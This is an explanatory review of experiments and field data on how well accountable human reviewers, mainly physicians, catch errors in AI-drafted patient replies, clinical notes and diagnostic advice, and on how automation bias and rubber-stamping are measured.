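# Do accountable reviewers rubber-stamp AI-drafted work? The evidence from experiments and the field

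## What it means to review a draft well, and how that is measured

An accountable reviewer is a person who approves a piece of work and answers for it professionally, legally or within an organisation. In many jobs, an AI system now drafts the work, such as a reply to a patient, a police report or a change to a computer program, and a person reads the draft, perhaps corrects it, and approves it. A doctor who signs a note answers for it even if an AI system wrote all of it.

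Regulators and employers rely heavily on this arrangement. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) calls human review a "load-bearing safeguard" in AI governance. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect and address anomalies. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that employers, courts and publishers now hold senders responsible for what they send, however they produced it. These expectations assume that reviewers would notice a bad draft. It is hard to measure whether they do. The share of drafts they approve is the easiest statistic to collect, but it is close to useless for this purpose.

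### Two approval rates instead of one

Reviewers rubber-stamp when they approve drafts so uncritically that a wrong draft is about as likely to get through as a right one. A good reviewer's probability of approving a wrong draft, called the miss rate, is far lower than their probability of approving a right one.

In an invented example, three reviewers each receive 2,000 drafts, 100 of which contain an error. The draft error rate, the share of drafts with an error before review, is 5%. Each reviewer approves 1,900 drafts and rejects 100.

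| Reviewer | Wrong drafts approved (of 100) | Right drafts approved (of 1,900) | Overall approval rate | Share of approved drafts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1,900 | 95% | 0% |
| B | 40 | 1,860 | 95% | 2.1% |
| C | 95 | 1,805 | 95% | 5% |

If 100 of 2,000 drafts are wrong, a perfect reviewer, A, approves the 1,900 right ones and rejects the rest. Reviewer C approves 95% of the right drafts and 95% of the wrong ones, which is no better than choosing at random. After C's review, 5% of the approved drafts are wrong, the same share as before, and 95 good drafts have been held up. Both reviewers approve 95% of all drafts, so a manager who looks only at approval rates cannot tell them apart.

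The algebra shows how bad the problem is. Write *e* for the draft error rate, *m* for the miss rate and *a* for the probability that the reviewer approves a right draft. Then

approval rate = *e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *a*.

With *e* at 5% and an approval rate of 95%, this reduces to *m* = 19 × (1 − *a*). So *a* must lie between 94.7% and 100%, while *m* can lie anywhere from 0 to 100%. When errors are rare, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how the reviewer treats good drafts.

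The miss rate has a weakness of its own, since a reviewer who rejects everything never misses an error. Peh and colleagues therefore treat checking as a problem in signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick a signal out of noise. They take the hit rate *H*, the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, together with the false-alarm rate *FA*, the share of correct statements that the reviewer needlessly changes, and compute

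*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*FA*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve. The same formula works for whole drafts. Reviewer C has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 5% each, so *d′* is zero. Reviewer B, with 60% and 2.1%, scores about 2.3.

Signal detection also separates a reviewer's ability from their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before objecting. The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 5% of drafts contain errors, and a needless objection does as much harm as a missed error, objecting is worthwhile only when the evidence is at least 19 times likelier to come from a wrong draft than from a right one. If a missed error does 19 times as much harm as a needless objection, objecting is worthwhile once the evidence is at least as likely to come from a wrong draft as from a right one. So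 a reviewer who seldom objects may be doing the job properly, depending on the stakes.

Counting how often people agree with the machine has the same problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, points out that people who accept everything from an accurate system will perform well even though they are only complying with it. The review uses a stricter standard, under which reliance is appropriate when a person can tell correct advice from incorrect and acts accordingly.

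### Where the evidence comes from

Estimating either probability requires knowing which drafts were wrong. Researchers have used experiments with planted errors, logs of real work, and reviewers' own accounts, which differ a good deal in what they can establish.

A planted error is a mistake that experimenters or managers insert on purpose, so they know what a reviewer should find. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) wrote a software change of about 140 lines for managing employees' holidays and put one security flaw in it. They asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review the change, without mentioning that the study was about security. Eighty missed the flaw. The researchers then said that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what or where it was, and 20 of the 80 found it on a second look. Another code-review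 experiment, *Less is More* (2022), reports that developers told to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability than developers not given that instruction.

A miss rate depends partly on what reviewers think they are looking for. Volunteers who guess that a study is about catching mistakes will probably read more carefully than on an ordinary working day. The rate also depends on the mistake. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, 28 of 80 reviewers missed SQL injection, a textbook flaw that lets an attacker slip database commands in through an input, while 52 of 66 missed a less well-known flaw, an unchecked number that could be negative. Both flaws come from code that fails to validate its input. An experimenter's choice of which flaw to plant can therefore change the miss rate substantially.

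The inserted errors should at least resemble the ones machines make. Published studies find that machine-written summaries often add content that is not in the source and omit content that matters. Peh and colleagues copy both types of error. They insert the errors with a separate program after the AI has replied, because the model refused when instructed to state a falsehood.

The artificial setting of an experiment can bias the measured miss rate in either direction. Experimenters have reason to plant many errors so that they get usable numbers, but Naito notes that people disproportionately miss rare errors, so a laboratory miss rate may be too low. It may also be too high, because participants usually have no patient, licence or job at stake and may not try very hard. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Experiments in which professionals do a simulated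 version of their own job, such as the one in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, are more valuable because they are uncommon.

Logs of real work avoid the artificial setting of experiments. They record approvals, edits and times for people who are accountable for the outcome, but they usually don't show whether each draft contained errors. Naito shows why this matters. If *V* outputs come in, each has probability *p* of containing an error, and reviewers detect an error with probability *d*, then the institution observes *Vpd* errors and misses *Vp*(1 − *d*). A fall in recorded errors may therefore mean either that the drafts have improved or that the reviewers have stopped checking.

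Timestamps can also overstate how long a review took. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that physicians had dictated at two American health organisations. The median gap between a note's return to the physician and the physician's signature was 23 hours and 25 minutes, and the longest was more than 146 days. Active review time, the time a reviewer spends examining the work, is often a tiny part of such a gap, and many logs do not separate it from the wait.

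The same study is a rare case of real work that could be checked against a recording, because the physicians had dictated their notes. Most professional work has no such recording. To reconstruct what each physician had said, the researchers listened repeatedly at different speeds and checked patients' medical records. Even so, in a sample of 33 notes, each of the two annotators missed about 22% of the errors that the other had marked.

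Asking reviewers how carefully they check takes much less work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared self-reports with results. They gave 36 participants programming tasks to complete with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself, and planted defects that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants left the defect in place in 43 of the 71 tasks that contained one. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

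Self-reports are still of some use for comparing one person's reviews across tasks. The participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked averaged 4.14 on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 3.49 on tasks where they did not. But a survey in which professionals say they check every draft carefully is mainly evidence of what they believe about themselves.

### What reviewers miss in human work

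To tell whether reviewers trust a machine too much, we need to know what share of errors they miss when a person wrote the draft. That share can be surprisingly high, so an experiment finding that reviewers miss 60% of the errors in machine-drafted work would not by itself show too much trust in the machine.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent test papers to 607 peer reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They had inserted nine major methodological errors into each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper and missed 71%. Braz and colleagues planted a flaw in code they had written, and the reviewers they recruited missed it 55% of the time.

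The dictation study offers a slightly imperfect baseline from real sign-off. Physicians reviewed their own dictated words, but only after speech recognition software had produced the text and professional transcriptionists had corrected it. Zhou and colleagues counted 461 errors in the notes that physicians received and 328 in the notes they signed, a net reduction of 29%. Errors that could plausibly affect a patient's care fell by about half, from 41 to 21, so the physicians did better on the errors that mattered more. They still signed 17 notes with at least one such error.

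These figures should not be subtracted from a miss rate in another experiment, because errors such as a biased trial design and a missing input check are not equally easy to see. A fair comparison keeps the task and the errors the same and changes only the machine's part in the work. Researchers can give everyone the same flawed draft and vary whether reviewers believe a person or a machine wrote it, which measures whether they are more lenient with machine drafts. Or they can have a second group do the task without machine output, which measures whether the machine led people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

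*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compares assisted with unassisted reviewers in this second way. A default judgment is a court's ruling against a party who has not responded to a claim, and the AI in the study gives a recommendation on whether a case meets each legal requirement. The study counts over-reliance only where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation and unassisted reviewers had judged the requirement correctly. By this measure, over-reliance occurred across requirements but affected few cases for each, and assisted reviewers gained more from correct recommendations than they lost from wrong ones. Counting every accepted error would have attributed to the AI mistakes that people make without it.

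### Automation bias, complacency and workload

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Researchers measure it by comparing how people do the same task with and without the machine. It produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine left it out.

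The dictated notes include drafts that invite errors of commission and of omission. In one, the software changed Rapamune, a drug that prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, to verapamil, a heart drug. A physician who signed that line would commit an error of commission. In another, the software cut a list of four allergies to one, and a reviewer would have to notice that three were missing. Such omissions do get through. One physician dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. Only a baseline can show whether such a slip reflects automation bias or ordinary human oversight.

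Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means monitoring a machine less closely than the task requires. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) gives the standard account, based on a review of experiments on automated systems and decision aids. It found complacency when people had several tasks at once, so that manual work competed with the machine for their attention. Both complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. The paper argues that the two phenomena overlap and that attention is central to both. Its evidence predates AI systems that draft whole documents, and reading several pages of fluent prose may make different demands from watching a gauge or weighing an alert.

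A workload effect is a loss of review quality caused by volume, interruption or time pressure, regardless of who or what wrote the draft. Naito reports that promotions which cut patent examiners' hours per application lead them to search less, grant more applications and issue patents of lower average validity. Complacency also appears when people are busy, so a trusting reviewer and an overloaded one can leave identical records. Telling them apart requires a factorial experiment that varies the workload and the source of the draft independently.

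## Physicians sending AI-drafted replies to patients

In the United States, patients can write to their doctors through a patient portal, a secure website or app connected to the medical record. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that message volume rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high. Clinicians often answer outside working hours, and many hospitals now offer them AI-drafted replies to edit and send. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

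### Four bad drafts among eighteen

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, April 2025) reports an experiment on how well physicians check such drafts. Twenty practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each received 18 patient messages with AI draft replies, edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. The researchers examined whether each physician had removed these errors before sending the replies (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*).

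The errors differed in how much harm they could do:

- One draft misspelled the name of a medication. Many drug names differ by only a few letters, so a patient could end up reading about the wrong drug, or asking a pharmacist for it.
- Another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A patient who followed it might skip a dose or get one at the wrong time.
- A third patient described urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the draft failed to recognise them. A clot in a deep vein can travel to the lungs and kill within hours, so a reassuring answer may cost the patient the time in which treatment works.
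- The last message described a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a body short of insulin burns fat and the blood turns acidic. The draft offered general advice about stomach viruses. Vomiting and stomach pain occur in both conditions, but ketoacidosis can kill a child who does not get to a hospital.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix each error, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The average physician missed about two thirds of the bad drafts. Five of the 20 dealt with the child's ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts.

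The miss rate already explains why only one physician caught all four errors. If every physician had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, independently of the others, the chance of catching all four would be (1/3)⁴, or about 1.2%, and a group of 20 would include anyone who did so only about one time in five. The physician who caught all four may have been unusually careful or just lucky.

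Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent any given flawed draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, another four to eight must have edited the draft without correcting the error. In a log of real work, those physicians would appear as active editors.

These physicians removed a third of the serious errors, which someone editing without reading would not do by accident, so they were not rubber-stamping in the strict sense. But their review was a weak safeguard, because two thirds of the dangerous replies still got through.

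The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, even though an omission leaves no false statement to notice. The experiment included only four errors, too few to establish that physicians are no worse at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues' own experiments suggest that AI checkers are worse at it. They gave language models pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one with a single flaw, and counted how often a model scored the flawed note lower. Across eight ways of setting up the check, the models did so for 79% to 94% of notes with added or altered content but only 50% to 63% of notes with a fact removed, where guessing would give 50%. The two most dangerous drafts in the physician experiment had errors of omission, the kind an automated second reader would help least to catch.

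### What the physicians thought of the drafts

After the task, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 80% said it reduced their cognitive workload. Seventy percent considered the drafts accurate, and 75% considered them safe to use.

Nineteen of the 20 physicians had just sent at least one reply with a serious error, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent one. Like the programmers who were confident in code that still contained a planted defect, they had no way of knowing what they had missed.

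Physicians could reasonably find the tool helpful, though, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. They may also have taken "safe to use" to mean safe as a starting point for a careful reader. The ratings still show that a hospital can't rely on physicians' satisfaction to find out whether review is working.

### How far to trust the two-thirds figure

The small sample of 20 physicians makes the result imprecise but doesn't bias it up or down. When 14 of 20 people miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 48% to 85%. Having only four errors may matter more, since adding physicians would not make up for errors that were unusually easy or hard to catch.

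The experiment probably understates how often physicians miss errors in practice, because 4 of its 18 drafts (22%) were bad. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports that in an earlier simulation, 7% of GPT-4 drafts were unsafe if left unedited. A physician who finds an alarming draft early in a short session has good reason to read the rest more closely, and people tend to miss rare errors more often than common ones. Biro and colleagues suspected that even 14 sound drafts out of 18 had dulled the physicians' attention. If so, a tool whose drafts are safe 93% of the time should dull it further. Reviewing 18 drafts also gives physicians little time to become less careful, as they may after months of mostly good drafts.

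The effect of the artificial setting is harder to judge. The patients were fictitious, so some physicians may have tried less hard than they would at work. The physicians also had no real chart and no memory of the patient, and a physician who knows what a patient takes would be more likely to notice a garbled drug name. These differences suggest that the experiment overstates the miss rate. But the physicians also knew that researchers would look at their replies, and they didn't have a waiting room full of patients, both of which could have made them more careful than usual. The missing chart also does little to explain the worst misses, since the warning signs of the clot and the ketoacidosis were in the patients' own messages.

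The experiment's biggest gap is that no group of physicians reviewed the same drafts as a colleague's work or answered the messages without a draft. This doesn't distort the miss rate, but it makes it easy to attribute too many of the misses to AI, since reviewers also miss many errors in human work. Medical Economics lists several possible explanations for the physicians' misses, which the experiment cannot separate: reliance on the tool, a tendency to see one's own view confirmed, difficulty thinking of another diagnosis after reading a plausible one, and fatigue.

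### Edited drafts against replies from scratch

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) did include answers that physicians wrote without a draft. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft from OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and a third told the model what to change in its draft. Other doctors in the study then rated the answers without knowing how each had been produced.

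The doctors who could edit the text directly changed only 34 of 144 drafts, which is weak oversight if judged by the amount of editing. Yet these answers received fewer harmful ratings than the ones doctors wrote themselves (7 against 14). Those counts are small, but ratings of accuracy, completeness and safety across all the answers also favoured the edited drafts.

Replies can improve even when doctors edit few of the AI drafts, provided that the drafts are mostly good and unaided doctors also make mistakes. The doctors caught some errors, including a draft that told patients no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery and another that advised six hours of fasting when two were enough.

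The doctors also accepted drafts they would have written differently. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair in the bath, but left a draft that allowed it after one week because it was "not completely wrong". In the focus groups, doctors said they often did this. That may have been reasonable. If surgeons disagree about one week or two, accepting the draft does little harm, and doctors may have better uses for their time. The danger is that they may also accept plausible drafts that are seriously wrong. Sharma and colleagues planted no such drafts, so they could not measure how often that happens.

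Their comparison changes how the earlier result should be read. A physician who writes from scratch has to decide what is wrong with the vomiting child without first seeing a draft that suggests a stomach virus, so the four bad drafts probably made those four replies worse. The drafts may still have helped overall across the 18 messages. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know the net effect, which the miss rate alone doesn't measure.

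### Ignoring a draft is different from checking it

The physicians in the experiment had to work through every draft. Physicians in a clinic can ignore the draft and write their own reply, and according to logs, they usually do.

Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, analysed audit logs for 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. The logs covered more than 55,000 patient messages, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. When a draft appeared, the professional could click "Start with Draft", begin a blank reply or use the ordinary reply screen. They started with the draft 19.4% of the time. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its instructions to the model.

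Other hospitals have seen similar results. Hu and colleagues found that clinicians used no more than 20% of drafts on average in the pilots that measured use. In one of these pilots, clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts and sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports that drafts almost always needed editing before they were sent.

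People ignore drafts for reasons that have little to do with errors, so these figures don't rebut the experiment. Doctors who ignore four drafts in five may still trust the others too much. The New York system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. Physicians there preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred warmer ones. A physician can reject a draft for its length without checking whether its medical advice is right.

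The distinction is easier to see in symbols. As before, *e* is the share of drafts that contain an error and *m* is the miss rate. Let *u*₁ be the probability that a clinician uses a wrong draft and *u*₀ the probability that they use a right one. The share of used drafts that are wrong, before any editing, is

*e*′ = *e* × *u*₁ / (*e* × *u*₁ + (1 − *e*) × *u*₀).

Suppose that 7% of drafts are wrong. If a clinician uses 20% of right and wrong drafts alike, 7% of the used drafts are still wrong. If the clinician uses 20% of the right drafts but only 8% of the wrong ones, that share falls to 2.9%. Either way, the share of used drafts that reach the patient with an error is *e*′ × *m*, where *e*′ is the share of used drafts that are wrong and *m* is the share of those that the clinician sends without correcting the error. We can't infer *m* from the usage rate.

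Some evidence suggests that clinicians choose the better drafts. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, examined 1,570 real messages at Stanford. Clinicians had used the AI draft for 132 of them. The drafts they used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for those they discarded. Obvious errors, such as the wrong patient's name or a reply that doesn't answer the question, were less common in the drafts they used.

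A few subtler errors made up a slightly larger share of the errors in the used drafts, including failure to tell a patient to seek more urgent care, which was the flaw in the blood-clot and ketoacidosis drafts. This pattern makes sense, since a physician can spot a wrong name at a glance but not a missing warning. However, the evidence is very thin, because the used drafts contained only 36 errors and the share for missed escalation rose by 1.1 percentage points, or one or two errors at most.

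Another weakness is that a language model did the labelling. A physician independently reviewed 100 of the messages and found errors in 57, while the model found errors in 36. They assigned exactly the same set of errors to only half of the messages. The gap between 0.27 and 0.69 is large enough that it is probably real, but the exact numbers deserve little weight. Both numbers are also for drafts before editing, so Chen and colleagues show which drafts clinicians started from, but not how many of the errors reached a patient.

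If clinicians do reject drafts with obvious errors, the errors left to catch while editing are the harder ones. The miss rate among used drafts could then be higher than in an experiment that mixes easy and hard errors, even though fewer bad replies go out overall. These logs also date from when the pilots ran on GPT-4. Clinicians should use drafts from better models more often, and catching errors will then depend more on how carefully they check them.

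### Visit notes written by AI scribes

Physicians can leave a message unanswered, but they need a note for every visit. An AI scribe listens to the consultation and drafts the note, which the physician edits and signs. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at UC Davis Health in California in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024.

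The physicians assessed 356 of these drafts for errors and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, on a scale from 0 to 5. They found an accidental omission in 18% of the notes, invented content in 11.5%, and real information the scribe had recorded wrongly in 9.3%. Most errors were minor, but 19 notes (5.3%) contained one rated 4 or 5, meaning a serious or imminent risk. One of these notes included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, though the physician had never proposed it. Another recorded diabetes in a patient who didn't have it, and another left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed.

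The true rate of serious errors may well be higher, because the physicians counted only the errors they noticed while assessing notes of their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later. They were also volunteers, and most assessed fewer than the 20 notes the hospital had asked for. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 565 notes from three commercial scribes with transcripts of the consultations and found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at UC Davis. AI reviewers made the comparison, and two clinicians checked a sample of their findings. In a sample of notes, the share found to contain an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict the reviewing standard was. A figure such as 5.3% therefore depends as much on what the physicians considered serious as on the scribe's performance.

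In the vendor's data for 960 notes from the pilot, physicians changed 9% of the words in the median note and left 14.9% of notes unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of unedited notes as an early sign that physicians are becoming less vigilant. A sudden rise would be worth investigating, but the level itself is hard to interpret. The quality assessment found no concerns in 68% of drafts, so physicians could have read carefully and still left 14.9% unedited. Heavy editing isn't a clearer sign of care, because clinicians also edit for other reasons. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* describes them rewriting notes to meet billing and legal requirements and to match the habits of their specialty. In the pilot, the median share of words changed was 34.4% in ear,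 nose and throat notes and 8.3% in family practice notes. Physicians in both specialties could have been equally vigilant if the scribe was better suited to family practice.

The pilot did not link errors to edits, so we can't tell how many of the 19 serious errors survived into a signed note. If physicians were equally likely to leave a note unedited whether or not it contained a serious error, then roughly 14.9% of 5.3%, or 0.8% of notes (about 60 of the 7,545), would have entered the record with a serious error and no edits. The number would be lower if physicians read the notes before deciding to leave them alone. Serious errors that survived in edited notes would add to the total, perhaps by a lot, since many physicians in the messaging experiment edited a bad draft but left the dangerous part in.

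## Physicians given wrong diagnostic advice by a chatbot

The physicians in the messaging experiment all received the same four bad drafts, so we can't tell how they would have answered those patients with good ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that made that comparison for diagnosis. The trial recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can and can't do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the answers critically.

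In a trial run between June and August 2025, physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult their usual reference sources and a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians had access to the unaltered recommendations, while the other half had access to a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's public record, the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

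Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. Under the trial's pre-registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their leading diagnosis, and sensible next steps. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

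These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the advice given to the flawed group was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the raw gap of 14.4 points in leading diagnoses becomes about 29 points on the three flawed ones. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably nearer 40 points. By this rough estimate, those physicians still reached the right leading diagnosis in about half of the flawed cases.

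Haste probably doesn't explain much of this, because the physicians had 12.5 minutes per case, and physicians in an earlier trial by the same team took about 10. Only an experiment that varies the time limit, as some in pathology have done, could settle whether haste matters.

### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Both groups had the same cases, the same tool and the same kind of training, so chance aside, the difference between them comes from the planted errors. But the flawed group also lost the good advice that the errors replaced. Let *R* be the average score on a case with right advice, *W* the score with wrong advice, and *N* the score with no AI. Then

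*R* − *W* = (*R* − *N*) + (*N* − *W*).

The trial measured the gap between the groups, *R* − *W*. Part of that gap, *R* − *N*, is help that the physicians with flawed advice never received. Only the rest, *N* − *W*, is harm compared with working alone. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the researchers used the whole gap as their measure of automation bias. The trial can't separate the two parts because it had no group without AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial of warning signals, can't separate them either, because all 72 of its physicians could see AI advice.

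The missing group, physicians working without the model, could change the interpretation a good deal. The team's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, included such a group. Physicians in that trial scored 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. In the trial with planted errors, the same doubling as before puts the score on flawed cases about 23 points below the score with unaltered advice. If good advice raised scores by 27 points there too, physicians given wrong advice did no worse than they would have done alone. The two trials had different participants and very different average scores, so this is only a possibility.

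Several studies from 2026 come closer to measuring the harm. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some consultations. The hidden suggestions provide a baseline, because a doctor who reaches the same wrong diagnosis without seeing the suggestion can't be following the AI.

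When the AI was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if its suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden, after adjustment. About two thirds of the apparent deference would therefore have happened anyway. That makes sense, because the AI's only input was the conversation, so if a doctor failed to ask a crucial question, neither had the answer. The remaining 17 percentage points could be automation bias or chance, as the difference wasn't statistically significant. The AI raised diagnostic accuracy overall, though one of the study's three authors works for the company that makes it.

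### How often physicians abandon a correct answer

Researchers can also ask physicians for a diagnosis before showing them the AI's answer, and see who changes their mind. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, worked through difficult cases, some with advice from GPT-5 and some without AI. Participants included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without. Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the participant saw a wrong suggestion.

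This result probably overstates how well participants resisted bad advice. The 69 answers in the denominator appear to be all the initially correct ones, including those where GPT-5 was also right and gave no bad advice. Participants could also list three diagnoses, so they could add a wrong suggestion without dropping the right answer.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each, first unaided and then with an AI's answer and the sources it cited. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, physicians gave up the right answer 17 times, or 35%. Those 48 decisions are a better denominator than all 521 initially correct answers, which would lower the rate to 3.3% and make it look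 about as reassuring as the kidney trial's result.

The physicians also rated whether the cited sources supported the AI's answer. When they thought at least one source supported a wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases. When they saw no support, they abandoned it in 2 of 25. The citations may have misled them. But the physicians rated the sources after seeing the AI's answer, and those who already found it convincing may have read the sources generously. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

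Physicians in both studies also lost accuracy by ignoring good advice. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the participant was initially wrong, and the participant failed to correct 93 of them. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians passed up the right answer 61 times and dropped a correct answer for a wrong one 17 times. When an AI is usually right, more general scepticism could easily lose more correct diagnoses than it saves.

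In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave American radiologists GPT-4's diagnoses of 20 real cases, including the wrong ones. When GPT-4 gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation, radiologists agreed with it in 81% to 90% of cases where it was right and 25% to 31% where it was wrong. Results were similar when it set out its reasoning step by step.

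Radiologists came much closer to rubber-stamping when GPT-4 gave them a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. They agreed with the top item in 75% to 88% of cases where it was right and 63% to 80% of cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of alternatives. However, GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format, and radiologists may have made some of the same errors without it.

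### Radiologists and a simulated AI

The best-known experiment on expertise predates most of the chatbot studies. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification doctors use to decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

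| Average experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 129.6 months | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, radiologists with more than ten years of experience did much better than the others, but they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. When the suggestion was right, the three experience groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital that measured accuracy only while its AI was working well would therefore see little difference between inexperienced and experienced radiologists.

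The most experienced group had only five people, and the middle group had barely a year of practice with mammograms, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The radiologists also read every image with a suggestion, so this experiment, like the trial in Pakistan, had no unaided readings for comparison. The fall from 82.3% to 45.5% therefore combines the harm of a wrong suggestion with the loss of a right one.

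### Whether expertise protects

Later studies mostly find that expertise helps, though not reliably. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with an AI that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its answers. A university summary of the study, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, reports that wrong advice with a fluent explanation cut lay people's accuracy by about 21%, while the physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students followed wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

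An expert can check an explanation against what they already know, while a beginner may have little besides the explanation to rely on. This helps only if the expert uses that knowledge. The physicians in the same study deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. People who sign AI-drafted replies or notes also see the AI's version first.

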